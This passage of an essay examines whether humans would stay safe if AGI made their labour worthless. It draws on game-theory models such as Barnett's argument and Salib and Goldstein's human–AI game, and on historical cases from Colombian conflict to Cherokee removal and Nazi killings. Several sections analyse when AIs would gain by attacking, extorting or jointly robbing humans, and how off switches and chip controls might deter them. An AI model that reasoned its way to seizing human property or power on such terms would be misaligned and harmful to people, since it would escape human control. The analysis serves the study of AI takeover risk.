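| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
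| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, average wages stay far above subsistence. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because they receive a smaller share of a larger economy. An accountant who keeps her job earns slightly less than in 2026. Workers who can't find a new job fare worst, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

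The muted data fit a future of modest change, but they would also fit the start of an extreme one, since Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely diverge before 2028. Their model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is one reason they stop at 2030. Electricians and builders do so well in the extreme scenario because AI makes the rest of the economy richer but can't do their work, whereas AGI as Barnett defines it could. Falling pay for electricians as well as accountants would therefore be much better evidence for his forecast than a shortage of office jobs.

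## When taking pays better than trading

If human labour loses its price, people will have less to offer anyone who might otherwise rob them. That alone doesn't make robbery worthwhile. A thief also has to succeed, and then has to live in a world where everyone knows that such thefts succeed. Taking what people own pays better than trading with them if

q·V − C − D > T

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, and V is the value of what people own. C is what the taker loses from fighting and punishment, D is what it loses because everyone's property becomes less secure, and T is what it would have gained from future trade with people. All values are measured from the taker's point of view, so V is what a field is worth to the AI that wants it rather than to the family that farms it.

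Suppose V is 100, q is 0.9, C is 20 and D is 30. Taking then yields 0.9 × 100 − 20 − 30 = 40. If future trade with people is worth 60, an AI does better to trade. If human labour has become almost worthless and trade is worth only 5, it does better to take. But if other owners would panic at the news, raising D to 90, taking yields −20, and the AI does better to trade even when trade is worth only 5.

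When labour loses its value, T falls, but the other terms can stay the same. In this example, the fall from 60 to 5 changes the AI's decision only if C and D add up to between 30 and 85. Above 85, taking doesn't pay even after the fall. Below 30, it pays even when trade is worth 60, so useful work wouldn't have protected people. Worthless labour is therefore a danger only where a thief loses fairly little through punishment and precedent.

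Nobody knows the actual values, but the condition helps show where Barnett and his critics disagree. Barnett accepts that T may become small and relies on C and D. His example of a selfish man who obeys the law for fear of prison is a case of high C. His critics expect C to shrink as AIs grow stronger, and many of them doubt that D would ever be large.

C and D also depend on who does the taking. An AI that robs one person hardly affects the security of property in general, so its share of D is tiny, but the police and other AIs can punish it. If all the powerful AIs join in robbing all humans, nobody is left to punish them, and the main thing holding them back is fear of the precedent they would set.

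### Why rivals usually prefer a deal

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* applies the idea to humans and AIs. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. The bargaining range is the 20% that the war would have destroyed. Neither side has to care about the other, which is why Barnett can expect even selfish AIs to prefer compromise.

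Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states fight anyway. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. Suppose AIs know they have a 70% chance of winning, but humans believe it is only 30%. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side expects to get 56% of them by fighting, and no split gives both sides that much. The AIs could announce that they are stronger than they look, but weak AIs would say the same to get better terms. Strong AIs could prove their strength by revealing a flaw in human defences, but humans would then fix the flaw. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because these rights would make it harder for humans to judge what AIs can do.

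Wars also start because one side can't bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose AIs have a 20% chance of winning today and will have a 95% chance in ten years. If humans fight now, they can expect 64% of the resources. In ten years the AIs could expect 76% from a war, so they would settle for no less, and humans would keep at most 24%. The AIs might promise today to leave humans 64% for ever, but nothing would hold them to it later. Humans therefore have a reason to strike while they are still strong, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

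The trap is most dangerous when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. If AIs gained strength slowly, they could give humans enough each year to make waiting worthwhile, but a sudden jump in ability might require more compensation than the AIs could provide.

*The Causes of War*, an outline for a university lecture, adds that wars can also start when the parties can't divide what is in dispute, or when keeping the peace is expensive. Both could apply here. Sole command of the world's armies is hard to share, and an AI that had to guard its data centres against humans for centuries might spend less by fighting once.

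### Peace on bad terms

Fearon's argument gives rational parties a reason to avoid fighting, but the weaker side still may not keep what it has. What each side can demand depends on what it would get from a war. If a war would destroy 20% of resources and AIs had a 95% chance of winning, humans could expect only 4% of the original resources from fighting. Peaceful deals acceptable to both sides would leave humans with between 4% and 24%. If a war would destroy just 1% and AIs had a 99% chance of winning, such deals would leave humans with between about 1% and 2%.

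That might still be a fortune. If AIs made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1% of it would be ten times the size of the entire economy today. But the stronger side can come back next year and ask for more, and each payment makes it stronger. If it promised to stop asking, that promise would have the same weakness as a promise not to attack.

A strong AI may not need to attack, because it can gain more by threatening to. In the example where D is 30 and trade with people is worth 5, taking yields 40. Suppose the AI instead demands payment and goes on trading, and the threat alarms other owners as much as a robbery would, so the AI again loses 30. Any payment above 65 then leaves it better off than attacking. People who expect to lose 90 in a fight would pay up to 90 to avoid one. If the payment falls between 65 and 90, there is no war, and people keep between 10 and 35 of their original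 100.

If trade with people were worth 60, people could ignore the demand, because the AI would lose by carrying out its threat. Useful work therefore protects people from extortion as well as from violence. Extortion is a problem for Barnett's argument that trade usually beats war, since extortion often beats war too. He would presumably answer that extortion is a crime. People would then be safe as long as somebody powerful enough wanted to enforce that law, and once AIs held most of the power, the enforcers would have to be other AIs.

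### Could AIs agree to rob people?

In an online debate, a critic accepted, for the sake of argument, Barnett's peaceful future, in which AIs do all the productive work and humans live well on income from property and taxes. The critic argued that the AIs would still have more to spend or invest if humans received nothing or no longer existed. In the critic's view, the only obstacle is that the AIs would have to coordinate to change the system, and it would be unwise to bet that superintelligences couldn't do that.

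Another participant compared retired humans with today's pensioners. Young people could enrich themselves by passing a law to kill the old and share out their houses. They don't, because they hope to retire themselves, they love their parents, and they would have to organise against people who already hold a lot of power. Of these reasons, only the difficulty of organising would apply to AIs that neither aged nor cared about humans.

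Barnett doubts that the AIs would form a single group with a common interest. More intelligent AIs need more computing power, so owners will use the least intelligent one that can do each job. He expects AIs at many levels of intelligence, from roughly human to far beyond, and thinks superintelligences might not produce most of the economy's output. An AI doing a small shop's accounts would have reason to worry about a rule that let smarter agents rob less productive ones, because it could be the next victim. Whether its worry had any effect would depend on how much power such AIs had.

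He also sees no natural line between those who would take property and those who would lose it. Humans would differ from AIs in being biological and older, but upgraded humans might be just as clever. AIs might find it more sensible to divide workers from property owners, which is already a familiar conflict. That is only partly reassuring, because retired humans would own property without working, and so would lose under that division too. But they would have strong allies in the AIs that lived on their investments.

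Barnett also argues that an AI that helped to confiscate human property would have to wonder who might later confiscate its own. He adds that quadrillions of AIs might find it very hard to act together, however clever each one was. He expects legal systems to become more robust as intelligence increases, though he concedes his evidence for this isn't strong.

In reply to the point about numbers, the critic argued that if superintelligences learned to align weaker AIs with their own goals, large groups of AIs would behave for many purposes like one large AI. Coordination would then depend on how many different sets of goals there are. A quadrillion AIs that served five sets of goals could coordinate much as five companies fix a price. This is a serious reply, because AI workers start as copies of one another. But it assumes that AIs will solve a problem that human researchers haven't solved.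 If the problem is solvable, humans might solve it first and build AIs that respect human property.

The critic also thought that precedent would eventually stop mattering. Once technology had reached its limits, AIs could foresee every remaining shock to their economy and politics, and work out whether robbing humans would ever harm them later. If it wouldn't, D would be zero. But the AIs would have to predict one another, not only the weather and the economy, and rivals of equal intelligence are hard to predict. Until they could, an AI would still have reason to fear the precedent.

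### Property rights as an equilibrium

A participant who sided with Barnett made the argument about precedent more precise. A group that could gain by robbing another may hold back because others could then rob it in the same way. On this view, firm property rights are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can profit from breaking them on their own. The participant gave two conditions for this: nobody can be sure who will be powerful later, and agents either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation.

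Suppose an AI owns wealth of 1,000, and its share of everything taken from humans would be 10. If the theft raises the chance that others will confiscate the AI's own wealth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, it loses 1 a year on average, which cancels the gain after ten years. As AIs grow richer, human property shrinks relative to their own wealth, so even a slight risk of confiscation can outweigh the gain from taking it. An AI that was certain of remaining dominant could keep the 10 without this risk.

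The opponent in this exchange replied that the theory depends on many unstated assumptions, such as how much AIs would have to dislike risk and how specialised they would be. If every AI could do every job, AIs would lose less from a breakdown in trade than people do, and property rights would be worth less to them, though nobody in the exchange offered numbers.

A more basic difficulty is that the same game can have several equilibria. AIs might respect everyone's property, or only each other's. If each AI expected the others to punish theft from AIs but ignore theft from humans, the arrangement that excludes humans would also be stable. The theory explains why powerful agents would want some system of property, but not whose property it would protect.

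Humans would already be inside the system, though. To push them out, many AIs would have to change their expectations at about the same time, and any that moved too early would risk punishment. This difficulty may well keep people safe for a long time, but it is less reassuring over thousands of years, because the AIs would need to coordinate the change only once.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

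Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma is between humans and misaligned AIs of moderate power, which are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not strong enough to win a war without heavy losses. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking total control of them, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. The payoffs are schematic, and only their order matters.

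| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, though they could have had 3,000 each.

Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off. A legal right not to be switched off works in some cases. Salib and Goldstein describe a case where humans exploit AIs for a payoff of 3,500 and the AIs obey for 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 they would get from a war. But this works only if humans get more than 3,000 and the AIs more than 1,000, which is impossible if a successful one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would also doubt the promise not to switch them off, since every concession to them makes humans worse off.

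Humans and AIs can't rely on a peace treaty either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. If either side cheats, the other can sue, and the damages make cheating less profitable than keeping the bargain.

Each honoured contract gives each side a payoff of only 3, but they can then make another one. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. At one round a day, that takes about four and a half years.

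Peace still isn't certain, because either side would attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs contract and property rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for them. Humans would then be giving up a valuable advantage, which would be a sign of good faith.

The model also overstates the incentive to trade. An attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had already earned from trade. A real AI that had traded for four years might keep those earnings, and would compare the 5,000 only with what it could still gain from trade. This is why T in the condition for taking counts only future gains. A long history of friendly trade may build trust, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to keep trading once it expects little from future trade.

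Salib and Goldstein also leave out impatience. They say that including it would generally mean only that cooperation needs more rounds, but for a very impatient AI no number of rounds would be enough. At one round a day, an AI that discounted future gains by more than about 20% a year would value all its future trade at less than 5,000, however long the trade continued. An economy that doubled every year could make AIs that impatient, because resources seized today would be worth much more than the same resources a year later. Trade could then compete with seizure only if it also became more valuable every year.

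There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. It also cites an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But everyone in these studies had something to offer. If trade helps keep people peaceful, its disappearance should worry Barnett, and his critics were right to ask about it.

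### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to offer, the AIs' best strategy is again to attack at once. If each contract were worth 0.3 instead of 3, the AIs would need nearly 46 years of daily trade to earn 5,000.

Even trade that is valuable now may not keep the peace if both sides can see when it will end. Daniel Filan raised this worry with Salib in episode 44 of the AXRP podcast, and Salib agreed that a predictable end in the near future would probably mean conflict today. On the last day of useful trade, neither side loses anything by attacking. Both know this the day before, so each would rather attack that day, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the present. Salib said the end has to be close enough to affect today's decisions, and that an end two million years away might not matter.

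The game therefore requires both sides to believe that trade could go on indefinitely. Filan joked that perhaps people shouldn't investigate whether it could, or should keep the answer from the AIs. Salib thought it would probably be better to know more. An AI might take Barnett's own forecast that wages will probably fall below subsistence as a sign that trade will end. But even badly paid work can be worth something to a buyer, so wages below subsistence don't mean that T is zero.

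People could also sell their property to AIs. If AIs value land or minerals more than the human owners do, both sides gain from a sale, whereas a war might destroy what the AIs wanted to buy. Salib and Goldstein point out that this protects people only until they have sold the resources.

One argument about the longer run is based on comparative advantage. It concerns a hypothetical AI that wants above all to discover prime numbers and does every job better than humans. If a shortage of chips limits its work, it may hire people to look after its servers so that it can use every chip to search for primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so they don't compete with it for them. If the AI is short of energy instead, people do compete with it, and it would rather take the power stations and let people starve. More capable AIs might relieve the energy shortage by building fusion reactors,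 but the chip shortage that gave the AI a reason to hire people could also end.

Filan objected that a superintelligence might find it easier to clean its own servers than to explain the job to a human, and Salib agreed that this could happen.

Salib also gave Guatemala as a real example of restraint. The United States faces no military obstacle to seizing the country's natural resources, he said, but war is costly and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. He added that the politics of this had changed notably in recent months. The example may support Barnett more than it supports Salib. Americans can buy coffee from many countries, and an invasion would alarm every other small state and anger many Americans, so C and D may protect Guatemala more than the coffee trade does.

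People could also try to raise C directly. Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs with legal rights from buying weapons, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. A shortage of these chips would hurt AIs more than people, since most ordinary computing doesn't need them. In the first example, adding 40 to C would be enough to prevent an attack even when trade was worth only 5. This protection doesn't depend on anyone wanting human labour, but people would have to keep control of the system, which would be harder once AIs ran the chip factories.

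## What history shows about people whose labour is not needed

The value of people's work is one of several terms in the condition for taking. If that term matters much in practice, people whose labour became cheap should have suffered more violence and lost more property than people whose labour stayed expensive. Economists and political scientists have looked for this pattern in civil wars, on frontiers, in oil states and in the spread of the vote. They have found it in some cases, but in others the people in most danger were those whose work was most wanted.

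### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports coffee, which takes many workers to produce, and oil, which takes few. During its civil war, the prices of both swung widely for reasons that had little to do with the fighting. Frost in Brazil pushed coffee prices up in 1994, and bigger harvests in Brazil and Vietnam brought them down after 1997.

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used these swings to study 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. They checked whether violence rose more in places that grew a lot of coffee than in places that grew little when the coffee price fell, and they made the same comparison for oil. Comparing changes removes the influence of lasting differences between coffee districts and other places, such as mountains, and of anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Fighting in the coffee districts could itself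 raise the world price, so they used only the coffee price movements they could predict from the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia.

The table gives their estimates for an average producing municipality, compared with municipalities that produced none.

| Violence per year | Coffee price halves, 1997–2003 | Oil price nearly quadruples, 1998–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks by left-wing guerrillas | +18% | no clear effect |
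| Attacks by right-wing paramilitaries | +31% | +14% |
| Clashes between armed groups | +22% | no clear effect |
| War deaths | +14% | no clear effect |

Dube and Vargas report a 68% fall in coffee prices and a 137% rise in oil prices, but these are changes in the logarithm of the price, which the table converts to ordinary percentages. They estimate that the fall in coffee prices led to about 1,000 extra deaths over seven years. After the same conversion, wages in an average coffee district fell by about a third relative to other places, and hours of work by about a quarter, though the wage estimate is imprecise. Higher oil prices had no clear effect on wages, but they raised local government revenue in oil districts, and paramilitaries there kidnapped more politicians.

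Low coffee prices made it easier for armed groups in Colombia to recruit fighters. In a 2008 draft of their article, Dube and Vargas cite reports that the paramilitaries paid regular wages above the legal minimum, and that guerrilla groups at least fed and clothed their members. A coffee picker who could barely find work had less to lose by joining. High oil prices gave the armed groups more to steal. Dube and Vargas describe a pipeline with so many holes drilled in it that Colombians called it "the flute", and six oil towns whose mayors let one paramilitary group control more than half of their budgets.

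The draft explains both results with a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which people can either work or raid. In an invented case, suppose there are 100 people, and n raiders steal a share of everybody's income equal to 0.02 × √n. Let R be the income of all the owners of capital, measured in workers' wages. People take up raiding until it pays no better than working, which happens when

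n = [0.02 × (100 + R)]²

There are 9 raiders if capital earns as much as 50 workers, and 36 if it earns as much as 200. Raiding therefore spreads when labour becomes cheap compared with what there is to steal. AGI could make labour much cheaper while making land and capital more valuable. A robot owner would then face the same choice as the coffee picker, because sending a robot to raid would cost only the small rent it could have earned elsewhere.

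So the coffee result is bad news, but for a different reason than L Rudolf L or Drago and Laine give. Well-paid work reduced violence by keeping possible attackers busy. Nothing in the data suggests that armed men spared coffee growers because the growers' labour was valuable.

### How far the Colombian result travels

Coca, the raw material of cocaine, brings violence of its own, so Dube and Vargas checked whether falling coffee prices had pushed farmers into growing it. Satellite images showed no extra coca in the coffee districts, and the results for coffee held when they dropped every municipality known to grow coca. Nelson (2023), however, looked at two Colombian rebel groups separately and found that coffee incomes affected only the stronger group's violence.

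Other countries show a broadly similar pattern. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, pooled 46 natural experiments. Higher prices for crops that need a lot of labour reduced conflict, while higher oil prices provoked it. Because these opposite effects cancelled out, changes in commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average.

Minerals that people dig by hand fit this pattern less well. Digging for diamonds takes plenty of labour, but Blair and colleagues found that higher prices for such easily looted minerals also provoked conflict. A good wage does little to protect miners if robbers can easily carry off a month's output.

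For the largest wars, the evidence depends on how crops are weighted in the price index. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, used data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, counting a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people in battle in a year. With each crop's weight fixed, a typical rise in the prices of a country's crops reduced the chance of a civil war starting by about 30%. When the weights followed the country's changing exports, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Fixed weights seem the better choice, because a country heading towards war may export less of some crops, and an index that follows its exports would confuse cause with effect.

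Ciccone also mentions a study of 132 countries in which rising oil prices made conflict worse where the oil was on land and milder where it was under the sea. Rebels can drill into a pipeline far more easily than seize a rig. Offshore oil needs no more workers than onshore oil, so the value of labour was about the same in both cases, but the difficulty of stealing the oil still mattered.

### Treaties and battles in North America

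Settlers in North America wanted Native Americans' land much more than their labour, so this history is closer to the danger Yudkowsky describes. Yet for a long time they usually bought the land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why buying later gave way to war. According to The American Conservative's summary of their theory, the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons made fighting cheaper, while clear land rights that other tribes recognised made negotiation cheaper.

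Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles. From 1790, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade until about 1830, according to *Raid or Trade?*, a summary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change at 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

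One explanation is that settlers who wanted land could now leave the fighting, and its expense, to a national army. They had once had to fight for land themselves or rely on a local militia, but the United States built up a standing army during the war with Mexico in the 1840s. According to Reason, settlers then lobbied Washington to seize land for them, and officers found that battles brought promotion. Settlers could gain from a war even if it was expensive for the country as a whole.

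Trade had also been a reason for peace. Early English colonists valued friendly relations partly because the fur trade was profitable, according to an article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank. As the frontier filled with farmers, furs presumably mattered less to the people living there. Because trade lost importance in roughly the same period as force became cheaper, a count of battles by decade can't show how much each change contributed to the fighting.

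The count also makes the early period look more peaceful than it was. By the twentieth century the United States had paid some $800 million for Native American land, but Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government had used its military strength to push prices down. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) applies game theory to the violence and threats that came before negotiations. The 1835 Treaty of New Echota counts as a treaty rather than a battle, though only a small faction of the Cherokee signed it, most of the nation rejected it, and thousands died when soldiers forced them west.

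The removal of the Cherokee casts doubt on Barnett's hope that people would be safe because they already belonged to the legal system. The Cherokee had a written constitution, farms and recognised treaties, and in 1832 the Supreme Court sided with them against Georgia, but the federal government still forced them off their land. But they couldn't vote in American elections, and most settlers saw them as a foreign nation. Human property owners would start in a much stronger position, because at first humans would make the laws, run the courts and be the only other owners.

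### When scarce labour leads to slavery

People can also be in danger because their labour is valuable. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom and slavery tend to arise where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. If a peasant can leave to farm free land, no landowner can hire him for less than he would make on his own. A landowner who wants to live off other people's work must therefore stop them from leaving. Domar thought that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work could never all exist together. In Russia, as the state opened up vast new lands in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the nobles got laws that tied peasants to their estates.

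Russian peasants did not become freer when workers were scarce, so people are not always safe when others need their work. Scarcity did make peasants freer in western Europe, where serfdom declined after the Black Death killed a large part of the population.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer a model in which both outcomes are possible. They point out that for much of history most work was done under force or the threat of it. In the model, an employer can buy "guns", which make refusing a job worse for a worker, so that he accepts terms he would otherwise reject. Coerced workers work harder, but coercion always harms the worker more than it helps the employer.

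A shortage of workers has two opposing effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so forcing more work out of each of them brings in more money, which is close to Domar's reasoning. It also improves workers' outside options, meaning what they could get by leaving, which makes them less profitable to coerce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion increases only if the shortage raises the price of output by more than it raises outside options.

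As a rough illustration, suppose a plague makes each surviving peasant's harvest worth five silver coins more to his lord. If a runaway could earn only two coins more in the nearest town, the lord is better off hiring more guards. If the town would now pay eight coins more, coercion becomes less profitable, and the lord may have to offer better terms. On this account, western European peasants gained from the plague because they had somewhere to go, while Russian nobles could close off their peasants' escape and leave them worse off.

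The model also predicts that coercion works better in jobs that don't require workers to invest in skills useful only to one employer. An overseer can force a man to cut cane much more easily than he can force him to spend years learning one workshop's methods. This fits L Rudolf L's idea that modern states became freer because they needed educated workers. Valuable labour seems to protect people when it needs their willing effort or when they can take it elsewhere, but it may lead to their enslavement when neither is true.

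AGI would remove the motive for enslaving people, since nobody would bother to guard a worker who produced less than a cheap robot. Writers who worry about worthless labour seldom mention this benefit. But AGI would also remove the selfish reason slave owners had to keep their slaves fed.

Outside options could still protect people whose work nobody wanted. A family with a farm can feed itself even if no employer would hire them, much like the workers in Restrepo's imaginary town without AI. English history suggests how people lose such options. Many villagers grazed animals and gathered fuel on common land. Parliament, which landowners dominated, passed thousands of acts to enclose this land, most of them between about 1760 and 1830. The enclosures were lawful, and employers still needed the villagers' labour.

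Enclosure probably helped farms produce more food, and over the following century living standards rose for every class. But the people who lost the commons waited a long time for those gains. *Position* describes a period from 1790 to 1830, known as Engels' pause, when output per worker in Britain rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. Barnett can point to the long-run gains and his critics to the forty years of stagnant wages, but neither can conclude from this case that useful work made property secure. The villagers had plenty of work to offer and still lost the commons, and few of them could vote.

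### States that live on oil

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, and the idea is now the main historical support for the intelligence curse argument. If the idea is right, governments funded by oil should be less accountable to their people than governments funded by taxes.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that depended heavily on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences, and the effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products didn't. That contrast fits the worry, since a government can collect money from a mine with few workers but needs many people to bring in a harvest.

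Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people make fewer demands. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, oil can make a country rich without moving many people into the factory and office jobs where they learn skills and organise. Only the first explanation is strictly about taxation, and an AI economy could reproduce all three.

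Comparing countries at a single point in time can mislead, because many oil states might have been dictatorships even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and many of their estimates suggested a slight benefit to democracy.

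Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the long view hid a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. After governments took over the industry, oil wealth did seem to make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis, published the same year, found that oil and democracy are negatively related overall but that the relationship varies a good deal between regions. I think the most defensible reading is that oil money in a ruler's hands helps an existing dictatorship survive. There is much less evidence that it destroys an established democracy.

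Norway fits that reading. It was already a democracy with honest officials and strong trade unions when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. Its citizens kept paying high taxes, and the government put most of the oil revenue into a public fund. A country that had working institutions before AI made it rich might do equally well. But Norwegians still run the hospitals, teach in the schools and pay much of the tax, so their government has always needed them.

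*Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This may be true of Venezuela in recent years, but it is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have long supported their citizens with public jobs, free services and subsidies, although Saudis have little political power.

The Gulf states give another reason to doubt that people lose protection when their labour is not needed. Qatar's migrant builders and cleaners are less secure than the citizens who live off their work, so protection there does not simply follow the value of labour. Citizenship, family ties to the rulers and a place in the security forces count for more.

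### Mass armies and the vote

Some scholars believe that ordinary men won political rights because rulers also needed them as soldiers. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30 in 1918, at the end of a war in which it had conscripted many men who could not vote. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

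The need for large armies has risen and fallen. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They argue that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and supply them, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth.

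In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage also examined two centuries of inheritance taxes in nineteen countries. Giving more people the vote did little to raise the top tax rate, but mass mobilisation for war raised it substantially. When a government conscripted poor men's sons, voters found it easier to argue that the rich should give up some of their money.

There are many exceptions to the pattern of people gaining political rights because rulers need them as soldiers. Hitler and Stalin raised some of the largest armies in history without giving their soldiers any real say in government. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those in the South couldn't vote until 1965. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in an army. Being needed as soldiers may give people a good argument for rights and some bargaining power, but rulers can still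 refuse to grant those rights.

A more useful test is what happened after countries stopped needing conscripts. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country has since taken the vote away from the people it stopped conscripting. The top rate of American income tax, however, fell from 70% when the draft ended to 28% by 1988. Many other things changed in those years, so the end of the draft may have had little to do with the tax cuts. Still, the difference is what one might expect, because taking away a right that millions hold provokes them all at once, whereas a legislature can trim a tax or a benefit a little every few years.

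If AI followed the same course, people might keep their votes and legal rights long after their work had lost its value, but the payments they lived on might shrink. Retired soldiers were still workers and taxpayers, though, so people who had been replaced in every role would have less to bargain with than they did.

### Pensioners, disabled people and heirs

Rich democracies contain tens of millions of people who do no paid work and are not expected to. Pensioners keep their houses, disabled people receive benefits, and heirs live on dividends. Barnett's side often cites these groups because almost nobody proposes taking what they have on the grounds that they don't work.

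Several things protect people who don't work, besides workers' own hopes of retiring and love for their parents. Their relatives work, vote and serve on juries, and old people vote in large numbers. The idle rich can hire lawyers, and the courts that protect their shares also protect everyone else's savings. Even billionaires need the state to enforce their contracts, so they can't leave society and ignore its rules.

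These protections have also failed. After 1917 the Bolsheviks seized the estates of Russian landlords, whose management they thought they could do without. But they paid many engineers and former tsarist officers well because the new state needed their skills. Their usefulness seems to have protected them, at least for a while, though by the end of the 1920s the government was putting engineers on trial.

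Nazi Germany provides the most direct evidence about people with disabilities. Its propaganda called them "useless eaters", and school textbooks had pupils calculate what they cost the state. From 1940 to 1941, doctors in a secret programme murdered about 70,000 patients from hospitals and asylums. They chose victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do, and patients who could do useful work were more likely to survive.

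Families and churchmen protested, and in August 1941 Hitler stopped the central programme, but the killing went on by quieter means until the end of the war. Having people who cared about them gave the victims some protection even against a murderous government, though not enough. The same government killed millions of Jews while its factories were desperately short of workers, which shows that being useful as workers does little to protect people from those who hate them.

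Other groups have worked hard and still lacked the right to own property. English common law gave a husband control of most of his wife's property until Parliament changed the law in the nineteenth century, even though households depended on wives' work. Enslaved people had no property rights because their labour was so valuable to someone else. Legal recognition as an owner has often mattered more than whether anyone needed a person's work.

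### Would AIs have the same reasons?

An AI doesn't age, but it might become obsolete. An AI that expected a better model to replace it could want a rule protecting anyone whose work had lost its value, which would also benefit humans. This requires AIs to care about what happens to them after they stop being useful, and to write the rule broadly enough to include humans. An association of retired AIs could protect only its own members.

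AIs would have no obvious counterpart to family affection for humans, unless developers trained them to care about people. Upgraded humans might also protect their parents. Votes would protect humans only while elected governments controlled any force that AIs could use.

The dependence of the rich on the state is a better candidate for a safeguard, because it gives even selfish agents a reason to obey rules. If every AI needed a common authority to enforce its contracts, each would have to obey that authority's rules, including any that protected humans. But, as with property rights in general, AIs could want such rules for themselves without extending them to humans.

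The fear of precedent, on which Barnett relies, could carry over with little change, but it didn't save the Russian landlords. The seizure of their land alarmed property owners all over the world, but that didn't deter the people who took it, because they didn't want a system of private estates to survive.

### Somebody always needed people

In all of these cases, the powerful still needed some human labour. The American government didn't need Cherokee workers, but it needed settlers, soldiers and taxpayers. An oil sheikh needs guards and engineers. Hitler's government had reason to worry about protests over murdered patients because the patients' brothers were in the army. A ruler who relied only on machines wouldn't have to consider how his treatment of one group looked to another group whose labour he needed.

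Like the retired teacher's case, the peaceful cases therefore don't show whether a society would protect people if it needed none of them. Researchers can compare more useful people with less useful ones in the same society, but they can't observe a society in which nobody is useful. People whose labour isn't needed may be protected now because their society still needs other people's labour, so their safety is poor evidence of what would happen if it needed nobody's.

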